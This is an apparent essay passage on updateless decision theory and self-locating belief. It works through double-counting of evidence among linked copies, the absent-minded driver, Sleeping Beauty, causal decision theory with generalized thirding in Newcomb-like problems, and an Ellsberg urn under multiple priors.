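Ann's mistake has the same form. Let *h* be a hypothesis, such as "the coin landed tails" or "X is true". Let *n*(*h*) be the number of linked choosers who make the observation if *h* is true, and let *s*(*h*, *a*) be each chooser's share of the payoff if they all perform the act *a*. The whole payoff is then *n*(*h*) · *s*(*h*, *a*), and by the prior the act is worth

Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h*) · *n*(*h*) · *s*(*h*, *a*).

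If the chooser could equally well have been any member of a group of fixed size, the likelihood of the observation given *h* is proportional to *n*(*h*). The posterior is therefore proportional to *P*(*h*) · *n*(*h*). An agent that weighs the whole payoff by its posterior is maximizing something proportional to

Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h*) · *n*(*h*)² · *s*(*h*, *a*).

The likelihood enters the calculation twice, once through the posterior and again through the number of linked choosers. In the calculator example, this turns odds of 99 to 1 into 9,801 to 1. If Psy-Kosh's deciders pooled the winnings from their private tickets and made the same mistake, they would turn odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1 and pay up to 98.8 cents for tickets worth 90 cents.

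An agent can combine two sets of probabilities with two ways of counting the payoff. For a ticket that pays $1 if X is true, offered to every copy whose display reads "true", the results are:

| Probability of X | Winnings counted | Times the evidence enters | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, 50% | One copy's | 0 | 50 cents |
| Posterior, 99% | One copy's | 1 | 99 cents |
| Prior, 50% | All linked copies' | 1 | 99 cents |
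| Posterior, 99% | All linked copies' | 2 | 99.99 cents |

An agent that pays 50 cents has ignored the calculator. The updateless agent pays 99 cents because, under its prior, it expects its policy for the display "true" to apply to far more copies if X is true than if X is false.

### Is a posterior an input or an output?

One proposed lesson of the bet is that updating in general is part of an expected utility calculation, not something an agent does to its beliefs beforehand. An evidential agent that cares about everyone's winnings has to add up what its linked copies win, or give up evidential decision theory. So if it has to drop one of its two uses of the evidence, it must drop the earlier one, which means starting the calculation from its prior.

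Supporters of this view think the standard arguments for updating don't count against it. Some of those arguments count the observers in different possible worlds who would see the same thing. Others show that a bettor who doesn't update will accept a set of bets that together are sure to lose money. Both kinds support conclusions about what odds a person should accept, and perhaps what they should expect to see next, but not about which probabilities should multiply the winnings of a whole population. If "belief" means the odds at which somebody would bet, the agent's 99% belief in X is an output of the calculation. Other principles, such as a preference for simple hypotheses, can still guide the choice of prior.

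The arithmetic supports a weaker claim. It shows that the evidence should be counted once, but not at which step. An agent can still use its posterior if it counts only one copy's winnings, or divides the total by the number of linked copies. Christiano's bet is then worth −$9.01, so the agent still refuses it. That figure is the prior value of −$4.505*N* divided by *N*/2, the average number of copies who see "true".

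A better reason to start from the prior is that dividing can shrink a weight that is too large but can't restore one that has fallen to zero. When Omega's coin lands heads, the agent's posterior for tails is zero, so an agent who decides by the posterior won't pay, however the $10,000 is shared out. Dividing works for the deciders and the calculator because somebody makes the observation in every world that matters.

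A compromise is to use an observation only to rule out worlds in which nobody makes it, without giving extra weight to worlds in which many people do. With enough copies, some calculators will show "true" whether or not X is true, so this rule eliminates neither possibility. The agent still gives X a 50% probability, adds up all the winnings and pays 99 cents for a ticket. Under this rule, Ann also says no, because somebody becomes a decider whichever way the coin lands. But the agent refuses to pay Omega, because nobody sees heads when the coin lands tails. In a universe so large and varied that somebody makes every observation in every possible world, the rule would never eliminate anything, and an agent using it would always act updatelessly.

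DiGiovanni says he has some sympathy for a rule of roughly this kind, but he rejects the argument from the calculator bet. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, he maintains that a bad result from combining an update rule with evidential decision theory is no evidence that the update rule is mistaken. Update rules should be judged on epistemic grounds. It would be odd if people had to work out how much they cared about strangers, or whether their choices were linked to anyone else's, before they could decide how far to trust a calculator. Yet this seems to follow if the agent's prior is its only real belief. A selfish agent would be 99% confident in X, while an impartial one facing the same display would still be at 50%.

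This objection is strong against the claim that an agent shouldn't form posterior beliefs, but much weaker against updateless choice, which doesn't need that claim. Like the selfish agent, the impartial agent can be 99% confident in X, and it can still use 50% when it sums over all its copies. DiGiovanni would still ask why it should weight the total by a probability it no longer holds. The immediate answer is that summing over the copies already uses the evidence that moved it from 50% to 99%, so weighting by 99% would count that evidence twice.

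### A defence of counting twice

Some people think the agent should take the bet. One of them argues that the number of copies who bet is a real effect of the agent's decision, and that evidential decision theory is right to count it in addition to the update. To argue this, they compare two versions of the game, with 1,000 copies and a bet that wins $10 or loses $1,000.

In one version, every copy bets that its own display is correct, whether it reads "true" or "false". Whether or not X is true, 990 copies win $10 each and ten lose $1,000 each, for a total loss of $100. In the other version, only the copies whose displays read "true" can bet. If X is true, 990 copies win and none loses, for a total gain of $9,900. The defender sees this as a real improvement, because a copy in the world where X is true can no longer lose money.

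The observation about risk is correct, but the losses have moved to the world where X is false. In the defence, the loss there is $10, but ten copies losing $1,000 each lose $10,000. Under the prior, betting is therefore worth 0.5 × $9,900 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$50. That is half the loss in the other version because half as many copies bet on average. Restricting the bet to copies who see "true" makes the results more extreme, but each bet still loses an average of ten cents.

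Double counting is impossible when the number of linked bettors is the same whether or not X is true, because that number then carries no information about X. In the version where everyone bets, there are 1,000 linked bettors and the total is −$100 in either world, so the agent refuses whichever probability it uses. Another participant took this as a solution to the original bet, arguing that an agent should also consider the copies who see "false". That does solve it if those copies get a matching offer and their choices are linked to the agent's. But if only the copies who see "true" get the offer, the number of bettors depends on X again.

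An agent could also learn to count the same evidence twice without calculating a posterior. Suppose a training process runs the game many times with identical copies of a learning program. In each round it picks one of the two displays at random and offers the bet, at Christiano's stakes, only to the copies who see that display. If they bet, it rewards each of them with the group's total winnings. When the display is correct, 0.99*N* copies each receive a reward of 0.99*N*. When it is wrong, 0.01*N* copies each receive a penalty of 10*N*. Across all the copies, the rewards outweigh the penalties by almost ten to one, so the program learns to bet, even though the copies lose about $9*N* for every two rounds they play. If the process rewarded each copy only with its own winnings, the penalties would outweigh the rewards by about ten to one, and the program would learn to refuse.

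### Beliefs that predict

If beliefs are betting odds, it matters which bet we use to measure them. Ann will pay 90 cents for a private ticket on tails, but she wants the group to pay no more than 50 cents for a shared one. The shared price depends on how many people her choice is linked to, as well as on how the coin probably landed. Only the private price matches the probability that conditionalization gives. Somebody who treats beliefs as outputs therefore has to define them as the odds for bets that affect nothing else.

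People who think of probabilities as forecasts can explain more simply why the private ticket gives the right number. Over 1,000 runs of Psy-Kosh's game, Ann would be a decider about 500 times. If she looked at the coin each of those times, she would find tails about 450 times. This would be true whatever the charity received and whichever decision theory she followed, even if nobody asked the deciders to choose anything.

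The calculator's 99% is a frequency across different statements, not among the copies. If X is false, every copy whose display reads "true" is wrong. But if an agent checked many different statements, half of them true, about 99% of those marked "true" would be true. The agent could use that figure to predict what a proof would show, without first deciding whether it cared about anyone else's winnings.

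Armstrong doubts that probabilities have this independent meaning in the cases he discusses. He compares agents who defend different probabilities but always act alike to people who shout, some for the revolution and others for the king, and then all do the same things. He thinks it is hard to see what the beliefs mean if they never lead to different actions. He therefore treats the probabilities as "merely tools" for reaching decisions.

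His argument is strongest where people disagree about how to count copies of themselves. It has less force for Ann, because a decider who cares only about her own money would buy a private ticket at 60 cents if she gave tails a probability of 0.9, but not if she stayed at 0.5. By staying at 0.5, she would refuse a ticket that pays out nine times in ten. Ann can buy the ticket, forecast tails at 90%, and still say no when the organizer asks for her answer.

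## The absent-minded driver and Sleeping Beauty: when the posterior is disputed or depends on the policy

Ann's posterior is 0.9 whatever she plans to tell the organizer. In other problems, an agent has no posterior until it settles on a policy, because the policy determines how often the agent will face the choice. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced to game theory in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

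The driver is in a bar, planning his trip home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he misses both exits, he will spend the night in a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows this, so he can't plan to do one thing at the first intersection and something else at the second.

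### The plan made at the bar

Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The driver can do better by leaving the matter to chance. Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, using a fresh random draw each time. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

*V*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

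The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

The driver comes to an intersection. On 300 trips with this plan, he would reach the first intersection 300 times and the second about 200 times, so he should be 3/5 sure that this is the first. In general, this probability depends on his plan and equals 1/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the probability that he continues at an intersection. It is 1/2 for a driver who never exits and 1 for a driver who always does.

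The absent-minded driver learns nothing by arriving at an intersection, since he knew at the bar that he would reach one. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) explain how a probability can change without new information. Their passenger sits in a car that turns off at each of two intersections with probability 1/2. At the start, the chance of reaching the end of the highway is 1/4. At an intersection the passenger puts it at 1/3, because the car may already have passed the first exit. Suppose a $30 ticket pays $100 if the car reaches the end. The ticket has an expected loss of $5 at the start and an expected gain of $3.33 at an intersection. The passenger is right to refuse it at the start and buy it at every intersection. Buying at every intersection earns $5 a trip on average, because the passenger always holds two tickets when the car reaches the end.

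A side bet also confirms the driver's 3/5 probability of being at the first intersection. Suppose a seller at each intersection offers a ticket that pays $1 if the intersection is the first. At a price of *c* dollars, buying it every time has an expected gain, calculated from the prior, of 1 − *c* − (2/3)*c* per trip, which is positive for any price below 60 cents. An updateless driver would pay up to that amount. Unlike the earlier side bets, this one isn't perfectly separate from the rest of the problem, because a driver who continues more often buys more losing tickets. The stakes therefore have to be small so that the bet barely changes the best policy. If the ticket pays a cent and the other payoffs are in dollars, the best *p* falls by about a thousandth.

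### Reconsidering the plan

At the intersection, the driver might use his new belief to reconsider the whole plan. If this is the first intersection, continuing with probability *p* from here on is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². If it is the second, the same plan is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. He therefore maximizes

0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*).

The slope is 1.2 − 3.6*p*, so the best value is now *p* = 1/3. By this calculation, the new plan is worth 1.8 and the old one 1.6. But a driver who follows the new plan from the start gets an average of *V*(1/3) = 1, the same as if he never exited.

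The belief that led him to 1/3 also came from the plan he is abandoning. If he continues with probability 1/3, he reaches the second intersection on only one trip in three, so at an intersection he should be 3/4 sure that it is the first. The calculation then gives *p* = 1/2, which changes his belief again, and the new belief gives 5/12. The revisions converge to 4/9, the only value for which the calculation returns the value he started with. That plan is worth about 1.19, still less than the 4/3 he could have had.

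Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that a careful analysis finds "no paradox or inconsistency". In their view, a driver at one intersection can determine only what he does there. He should hold his behaviour at the other intersection fixed at the planned 2/3 and compare the two acts open to him now:

| Where the driver is | Probability | Value of exiting | Value of continuing |
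|---|---|---|---|
| First intersection | 3/5 | 0 | 2 |
| Second intersection | 2/5 | 4 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Continuing from the first intersection has an expected payoff of 2, because the driver will exit at the second with probability 1/3, for a payoff of 4, and otherwise reach the motel, for a payoff of 1. Exiting and continuing have the same expected payoff, so he has no reason to depart from the plan or its randomization. Piccione and Rubinstein had included the same calculation in their original paper and thanked Aumann and Roger Myerson for helping to shape it.

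The tie isn't a coincidence. For any planned *p*, with the belief 1/(1 + *p*) that goes with it, continuing beats exiting by

(4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*).

The numerator is the slope of *V*, so if continuing looked better at the intersection, a slightly higher *p* would have looked better at the bar. The slope is zero at the best plan, so neither continuing nor exiting looks better at the intersection.

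The driver used the same posterior in both calculations but got different answers because one compared whole plans and the other compared single acts. When he compared whole plans, he treated being at the second intersection as a fixed 40% possibility, although his plan affects how often he gets there. Piccione and Rubinstein note that Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility requires states of the world to be independent of the agent's acts, and "being at the second intersection" isn't. So the driver can keep his posterior for judging one act at a time, but he has to judge whole plans by *V*, which weights trips by the prior.

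Updating the belief along with the plan doesn't fix the whole-plan comparison, as a commenter on Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* worked out. With the belief set to 1/(1 + *p*) instead of fixed at 0.6, the driver maximizes (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest near *p* = 0.53. The belief is now correct for every plan, but the sum counts the single payoff from a trip through both intersections twice, the kind of double counting that misled Ann.

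Ann could correct her mistake by dividing the donation among the deciders. For the driver, dividing each payoff among the intersections on the trip removes the double counting, but the result, (4*p* − 3*p*²)/(1 + *p*), still peaks near 0.53. Ann could ignore the average number of deciders because it was five whatever they answered. The average number of intersections, 1 + *p*, changes with *p*, so the driver has to multiply by it to recover *V*.

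Dai's own solution is to write the trip as a program that calls the agent's code at each intersection with a new random input. The best code returns "exit" on a third of the possible inputs. This method never computes the probability of being at the first intersection, and one complaint in the discussion was that this makes it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. An updateless driver who wants such an account can work out the probability after choosing his policy. If he continues with probability 2/3, the probability that he is at the first intersection is 3/5.

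### What does the driver control?

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accepted that it is reasonable to hold the driver's act at the other intersection fixed, but denied that this is the only reasonable approach. Aumann and his co-authors had suggested that only a "mysterious psychic process" could let the driver control an intersection where he isn't. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what equally mysterious process would convince him that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

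An argument that persuades the driver to exit now would also persuade him at the other intersection, just as an argument that persuades Ann would persuade the other deciders. Holding his act at the other intersection fixed is easiest to defend as a check on a plan he already expects to follow. At *p* = 2/3, the check gives him no argument for changing his mind, so he doesn't need to ask what such a change would reveal.

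Piccione and Rubinstein also invented a version in which the driver can actually control his later behaviour. At each intersection, a program computes his strategy. If he types Y, he follows it. If he types N, he erases the program and installs another, which has him continue with a stated probability from then on. Suppose the original program has him continue with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. A driver who is 3/5 sure of being at the first intersection values Y at 1.6 and N at 1.8, so he types N.

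But a driver who types N would have done so at the first intersection, and the program wouldn't be there to ask him at the second. So if he is asked, he must be at the first, where the replacement is worth 1 and the original plan is worth 4/3. Whichever answer a driver means to type, he therefore has a reason to type the other. An updateless driver compares the two policies at the bar and types Y, because typing Y is worth 4/3 and typing N is worth 1.

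Even where it applies, the act-by-act check works only if the driver can randomize. If he can't toss coins, his best plan is always to continue, and at an intersection he gives each location a probability of 1/2. Exiting is then worth 2 and continuing only 1, so the plan fails the check. The plan of always exiting fails too, since a driver who expects to exit next time would get home by continuing now. Piccione and Rubinstein thought this was the strongest form of the puzzle, because being rational doesn't guarantee having a coin.

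Bad plans can also pass the check. Suppose someone chooses left or right today, forgets the choice, and chooses again tomorrow. Going right both times yields 2, going left both times yields 1, and a mixture yields nothing. Changing one choice while holding the other fixed reduces the payoff to zero, so "always left" and "always right" both pass. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a game of this kind.

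Itzhak Gilboa went further and treated the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to be the one who reaches the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that these agents have another equilibrium, in which one always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which is higher than that of any plan the real driver can carry out.

### Sleeping Beauty's two answers

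The driver's 3/5 comes from counting visits to intersections. Piccione and Rubinstein also considered counting trips and dividing the probability of each trip equally among its intersections. Under the best plan, a third of trips end at the first exit. The other two-thirds reach both intersections, so they add a probability of 1/3 to each. The driver would then be 2/3 sure he was at the first. Given that belief, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the best plan no longer passes the check.

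People also disagree about which of these two ways of counting to use in Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How sure should she be that the coin landed heads?

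Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer 1/3, because only a third of the awakenings over many runs follow heads. Unlike the driver, Beauty can't affect how often she will be asked, so halfers and thirders would still disagree if she had no choices to make.

The logarithmic score that revealed the posterior for the urn gives either answer here. Suppose Beauty reports a probability *x* of heads at every awakening. If her total is the sum of the scores from all awakenings, its expected value is

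½ · log<sub>2</sub> *x* + ½ · 2 · log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *x*).

The 2 is there because she gets two scores on tails. The slope is zero when 1 − *x* = 2*x*, so the best report is 1/3. If the experimenters average her scores within each run, the 2 disappears and the best report is 1/2.

| Report for heads | Expected score, summed | Expected score, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −1.38 | −1.08 |
| 1/2 | −1.50 | −1.00 |

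An updateless Beauty gives whichever report the scoring rewards. She doesn't have to decide which of the two numbers is her belief.

A scoring rule can change the best report even when everybody agrees on the probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rain and sun are equally likely, and an employer counts the score double on rainy days. The best report for rain is then 2/3, which distorts the forecaster's actual probability of 1/2. So even if the best report depends on the scoring rule, there may still be a fact about the posterior.

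Beauty's case is harder because the two sides disagree about which rule distorts the scores. A halfer thinks that summing counts tails twice, as the employer counts rain. A thirder thinks that averaging gives each tails awakening half the weight it deserves. So the scores can't settle the dispute or show that it is empty.

Frequencies helped Ann because she was a decider at most once in each run, so counting runs and counting occasions both gave her 90%. The two counts differ for Beauty, who in 1,000 runs wakes about 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails. Heads therefore accounts for half of the runs but a third of the awakenings. Halfers and thirders both accept these figures. If Beauty looked at the coin whenever she woke, she would see heads a third of the time, which gives thirders the better claim to a forecast made on waking. A halfer can reply that she was asked about this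 run of the experiment, not about a typical awakening.

AlephNeil, in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, argues that once an agent's strategy is fixed, such questions have definite answers, whatever the agent wants. He gives Beauty a calendar that shows α on one day and β on the other, but she doesn't know which symbol stands for Monday. Suppose she sees α. She had a 1/2 chance of ever waking to that symbol if the coin landed heads, and was certain to if it landed tails. Conditionalizing on "I wake to α at some point" gives heads a probability of ¼ ÷ (¼ + ½), or 1/3. By symmetry, β would give the same answer, so it is hard to see why she should say 1/2 before looking.

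The halfer can still answer the calendar argument. AlephNeil mentions a second recipe, which picks a run at random and then one of its awakenings at random. On that recipe, the chance that the chosen awakening shows α is 1/2 after heads and 1/2 after tails, so seeing α leaves Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2. The dispute is now about what exactly she learns from the calendar. AlephNeil concedes that he has no absolute justification for his own recipe, except that it gives the best reports when scores are summed. A critic in the discussion replied that probabilities in such cases depend on the agent's preferences more than they normally do.

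We can't use bets to decide between the answers unless we also say what Beauty takes herself to be choosing. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet, in a problem with the same structure, that gains $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails. If the experimenters offer it at every awakening, a halfer who judges each bet separately always accepts and loses an average of 45 cents a run. But a halfer who takes into account that she would accept twice after tails calculates 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.45 and refuses. A thirder who considers only the present bet calculates (1/3) × $1.10 − (2/3) × $1 = −$0.30 and also refuses. As with Armstrong's copies, either belief can lead to the updateless choice if Beauty combines it with the right view of what she controls.

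### Could the agent be inside the prediction?

Halfing and thirding also matter in Newcomb's problem if the predictor simulates the agent, because the agent then can't rule out being the simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) look for self-locating beliefs that would lead a causal decision theorist to the ex ante optimal policy in Newcomb-like problems generally.

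In the ordinary problem, where the large box is opaque, suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. By causal decision theory, taking one box is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

This assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich. The advantage of taking one box is $999,000 when calculated from the prior, twice as much, because two agents make the choice.

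With a less accurate predictor, the agent faces the same question as Sleeping Beauty. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the large box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The predictor is right 75% of the time. On heads only the real agent chooses, while on tails the simulation chooses too, so thirders assign a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation and halfers assign 1/4.

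With $1,000 in the small box, both beliefs favour taking one box. They come apart if the small box holds more, say $400,000:

| Method | Probability of being simulated | Advantage of taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| Policies judged by the prior | not used | $100,000 |
| Causal theory with thirding | 1/3 | $66,667 |
| Causal theory with halfing | 1/4 | −$50,000 |

The thirder's figure is the prior figure divided by 1.5, the average number of choosers, so the two always have the same sign. The halfer takes both boxes and does worse when evaluated by the prior.

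The general rule, generalized thirding, gives each decision point *s* the probability

E[#(*s*)] / Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> E[#(*s*′)],

where E[#(*s*)] is the expected number of times that someone reaches *s* under the agent's policy. For the driver this is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3), or 3/5. In 1997 Piccione and Rubinstein proved that when all the choosers are exact copies, every ex ante optimal policy is compatible with causal decision theory and these beliefs. "Compatible" here means that the policy passes the driver's check. An agent that expects to follow the policy finds no act better than the ones it uses.

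### Permitted policies and best policies

Predictors and twins needn't copy an agent exactly. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the police have caught Dorothea and her twin Theodora robbing a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Whatever Theodora does, Dorothea gains 2 by testifying rather than staying silent, and she gains 3 if Theodora stays silent. But Theodora makes her decision twice, with a drug that erases her memory, and Dorothea gets the 3 only if Theodora stays silent both times.

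Dorothea believes that Theodora reasons much as she does, only less decisively. If Dorothea stays silent with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to stay silent each time with probability

*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

By the prior, the policy is worth 2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)². Theodora behaves as if she simulated Dorothea three times, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Over two decisions that makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so generalized thirding makes Dorothea 6/7 sure that she is a simulation. Three policies then pass the check:

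| Probability of staying silent | Value by the prior | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | worst of all policies |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | best of all policies |

So the adjusted beliefs permit the best policy but don't single it out. If Dorothea expects to stay silent with probability 0.36, she finds the two acts equally good and has no reason to change, even though every other policy would be better. The check depends only on the slope of the prior value, which is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. To pick 0.88, she would have to compare the three policies by the prior, as an updateless agent does from the start.

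Simulations can't reproduce every kind of dependence, since a finite number of sampled acts always gives a polynomial in *p*. Cooper and colleagues therefore define a broader rule that doesn't mention simulations, generalized generalized thirding. Take any part *j* of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy π through a function *F*<sub>*j*</sub>. If the agent shifts its policy a small distance ε towards the act *a*, the rule describes the change as

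*F*<sub>*j*</sub>(π + ε(*a* − π)) ≈ *F*<sub>*j*</sub>(π) + ε · ρ<sub>*j*</sub> · (τ<sub>*j*</sub>(*a*) − *F*<sub>*j*</sub>(π)).

Here τ<sub>*j*</sub>(*a*) is the behaviour that *j* moves towards, and the weight ρ<sub>*j*</sub> measures how fast *j* moves. The agent's probability of being at one of *j*'s decision points is proportional to ρ<sub>*j*</sub> times the expected number of visits to that point. When the agent considers doing *a* there, it assumes the result will be τ<sub>*j*</sub>(*a*).

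This works whenever the dependence functions are differentiable, meaning they have no jumps or corners. Cooper and colleagues prove that a policy is then permitted exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's prior value at a positive rate. Every ex ante optimal policy meets that condition.

### Are these still beliefs?

A drawback of this result is that the weights aren't unique. In a second version of the twins' problem, Dorothea also takes a drug, which makes her choose at random 20% of the time, and Theodora's chance of staying silent both times equals Dorothea's overall chance of silence. One permitted set of weights makes Dorothea 5/6 sure that she is Theodora, while another makes her 2/3 sure. Both support staying silent, which is the best policy. But at most one of these numbers can be the frequency with which someone in Dorothea's position turns out to be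 Theodora, and nothing in the problem favours either.

Cooper and colleagues do require that the beliefs not depend on what the agent wants, so nobody can adjust them just to make a favourite act look good. They also suggest that if something is certain to behave exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy. This would give the agent a reason to identify with a prediction that involves no simulation. The suggestion is easier to accept for a running program than for a long-dead predictor's notes on the agent's habits, because notes don't observe any boxes.

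In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues extend their rule to policies that respond to several observations. The drawback, as Omega's coin shows, is that the extension lets an agent identify with things that haven't observed what it has. The agent's response to heads and Omega's prediction of that response on tails each occur with probability 1/2 and follow the policy exactly, so an agent that seems to see heads should be only 50% sure that the coin landed heads. If it landed tails, the agent is part of Omega's prediction, and paying causes Omega to hand over the $10,000. By causal decision theory, paying is therefore worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

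The updateless agent reached the same figure while remaining certain of heads. Offering the 99.9-cent ticket doesn't distinguish the two agents, because buying it inside a prediction changes nothing and both will buy it. But the updateless agent has kept its ordinary posterior and weighs policies by another distribution, while the other agent has changed its beliefs until they lead to the same payment.

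### A bottle of wine

Sometimes the dependence on the policy is too abrupt for any adjustment of beliefs to handle. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, an agent receives a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned the wine if it foresaw any chance, however small, that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100. The best policy by the prior is never to drink, since any other policy guarantees that the wine is poisoned.

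An agent that expects to follow this policy can be sure that the wine is good. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is inside the prediction, its act makes no difference, because it expects the real agent to leave the wine alone whether or not the wine is poisoned. So under causal decision theory, it should drink as long as it gives some probability to being the real agent.

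Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief avoids this if it meets two modest conditions. First, an agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and must think that choosing an act in the copy's situation makes the copy more likely to perform it. Second, the agent must give no probability to situations that can't arise under its policy. The second condition rules out an agent that abstains because it fears the wine is poisoned, when the wine is never poisoned under its policy.

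The failure depends on the jump at a drinking probability of zero. Suppose the predictor instead simulated the agent 1,000 times and poisoned the wine if any simulation drank. The chance of poison would then rise smoothly with the probability of drinking, and the best policy by the prior would be to drink with a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Causal decision theory with thirding permits that policy, which is hard to distinguish in practice from never drinking.

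Smoothness isn't enough if the copies can't randomize independently. Suppose an agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if the simulation takes neither. If the agent's random choices always match the simulation's, any box it takes will be empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither will value each box at $1.50 on average, so under causal decision theory it should pay the dollar. An updateless agent takes neither box because, judged by the prior, any policy of taking one loses a dollar each time the agent pays.

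## Ellsberg's urn: a belief state that remembers what was at stake in excluded outcomes

Every agent so far has started from a single prior, even when people disagreed about its posterior. An agent that doesn't know enough to settle on one prior can use a set of them. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such agents in 1989. The agent finds each option's lowest expected value across the priors in the set, then picks the option for which this value is highest. An agent that follows this rule can abandon the plan it had judged best after an ordinary observation, in a game with no predictors or copies.

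The game is a variant of a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins $100 without betting. If it isn't, the agent must bet on red or on black, and wins $100 if the bet is right.

### The plan and the reversal

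The agent has one prior for each possible number of black balls, from 0 to 60. Three of them are enough to show what happens:

| Black balls in the urn | Plan to bet on black | Plan to bet on red | Black, after "not yellow" | Red, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $66.67 | $100.00 | $0 | $100.00 |
| 30 | $66.67 | $66.67 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 60 | $66.67 | $33.33 | $66.67 | $33.33 |
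| Lowest value | $66.67 | $33.33 | $0 | $33.33 |

An agent that plans to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, and 60 of the 90 balls always are. An agent that plans to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, and as few as 30 balls may be. So beforehand the agent should plan to bet on black.

The agent then hears "not yellow" and conditionalizes each prior separately. The urn may contain no black balls, in which case a bet on black is sure to lose. A bet on red wins at least a third of the time, so the agent switches to red. If it can toss a coin to choose the colour, it will prefer that, since the coin guarantees an even chance of winning. But a plan to toss the coin, judged beforehand, has a lowest value of $50, which is less than $66.67.

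Both assumptions behind the agreement of prior and posterior hold here. The agent's payoff depends only on the ball drawn and its bet, and its policy doesn't affect the draw. But the proof also relied on having a single prior, which makes a policy's value a sum with one term for each observation. This agent takes the lowest of many such sums, and the prior that minimizes the whole sum needn't minimize each term. The urn with no black balls is the worst one for a bet on black after "not yellow", but it also has the most yellow balls, so the plan as a whole does no worse with that urn than with any other.

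### Putting the yellow balls back

To stay with its plan after hearing "not yellow", the agent can keep two things for each prior: the probabilities of red and black, without rescaling them, and the payoff it expected from yellow, which is $100 times the probability of a yellow ball.

| Black balls in the urn | Red | Black | Expected from yellow | Total if it bets on black | Total if it bets on red |
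|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | $66.67 | $66.67 | $100.00 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $33.33 | $66.67 | $66.67 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | $0 | $66.67 | $33.33 |

The lowest total is $66.67 for black and $33.33 for red, so the agent bets on black as planned.

The agent needs both the unscaled probabilities and the yellow column. Without the yellow column, a bet on red would be worth $33.33 in every urn and a bet on black would be worth nothing in the urn with no black balls, so the agent would again choose red. The unscaled probabilities preserve how likely the message was under each prior, which was 1/3 if there were no black balls and 1 if there were 60. They also keep the bet's payoffs on the same scale as the payoff from yellow.

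In symbols, let *E* be the set of outcomes that the evidence leaves open. The agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of

min<sub>*P*</sub> [ Σ<sub>*w* in *E*</sub> *P*(*w*) · *U*(*w*, *a*) + *k*<sub>*P*</sub> ],

where *k*<sub>*P*</sub> is the expected payoff from the excluded outcomes under the prior *P*.

With a single prior there is no minimum to take, and *k*<sub>*P*</sub> adds the same amount to every act, so the agent can leave it out and use the ordinary posterior. The engineer could ignore the green boilers after a red light for the same reason. With several priors, the agent has to keep *k*<sub>*P*</sub> because it varies between priors and so affects which one is the worst case.

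### The same message with no prize for yellow

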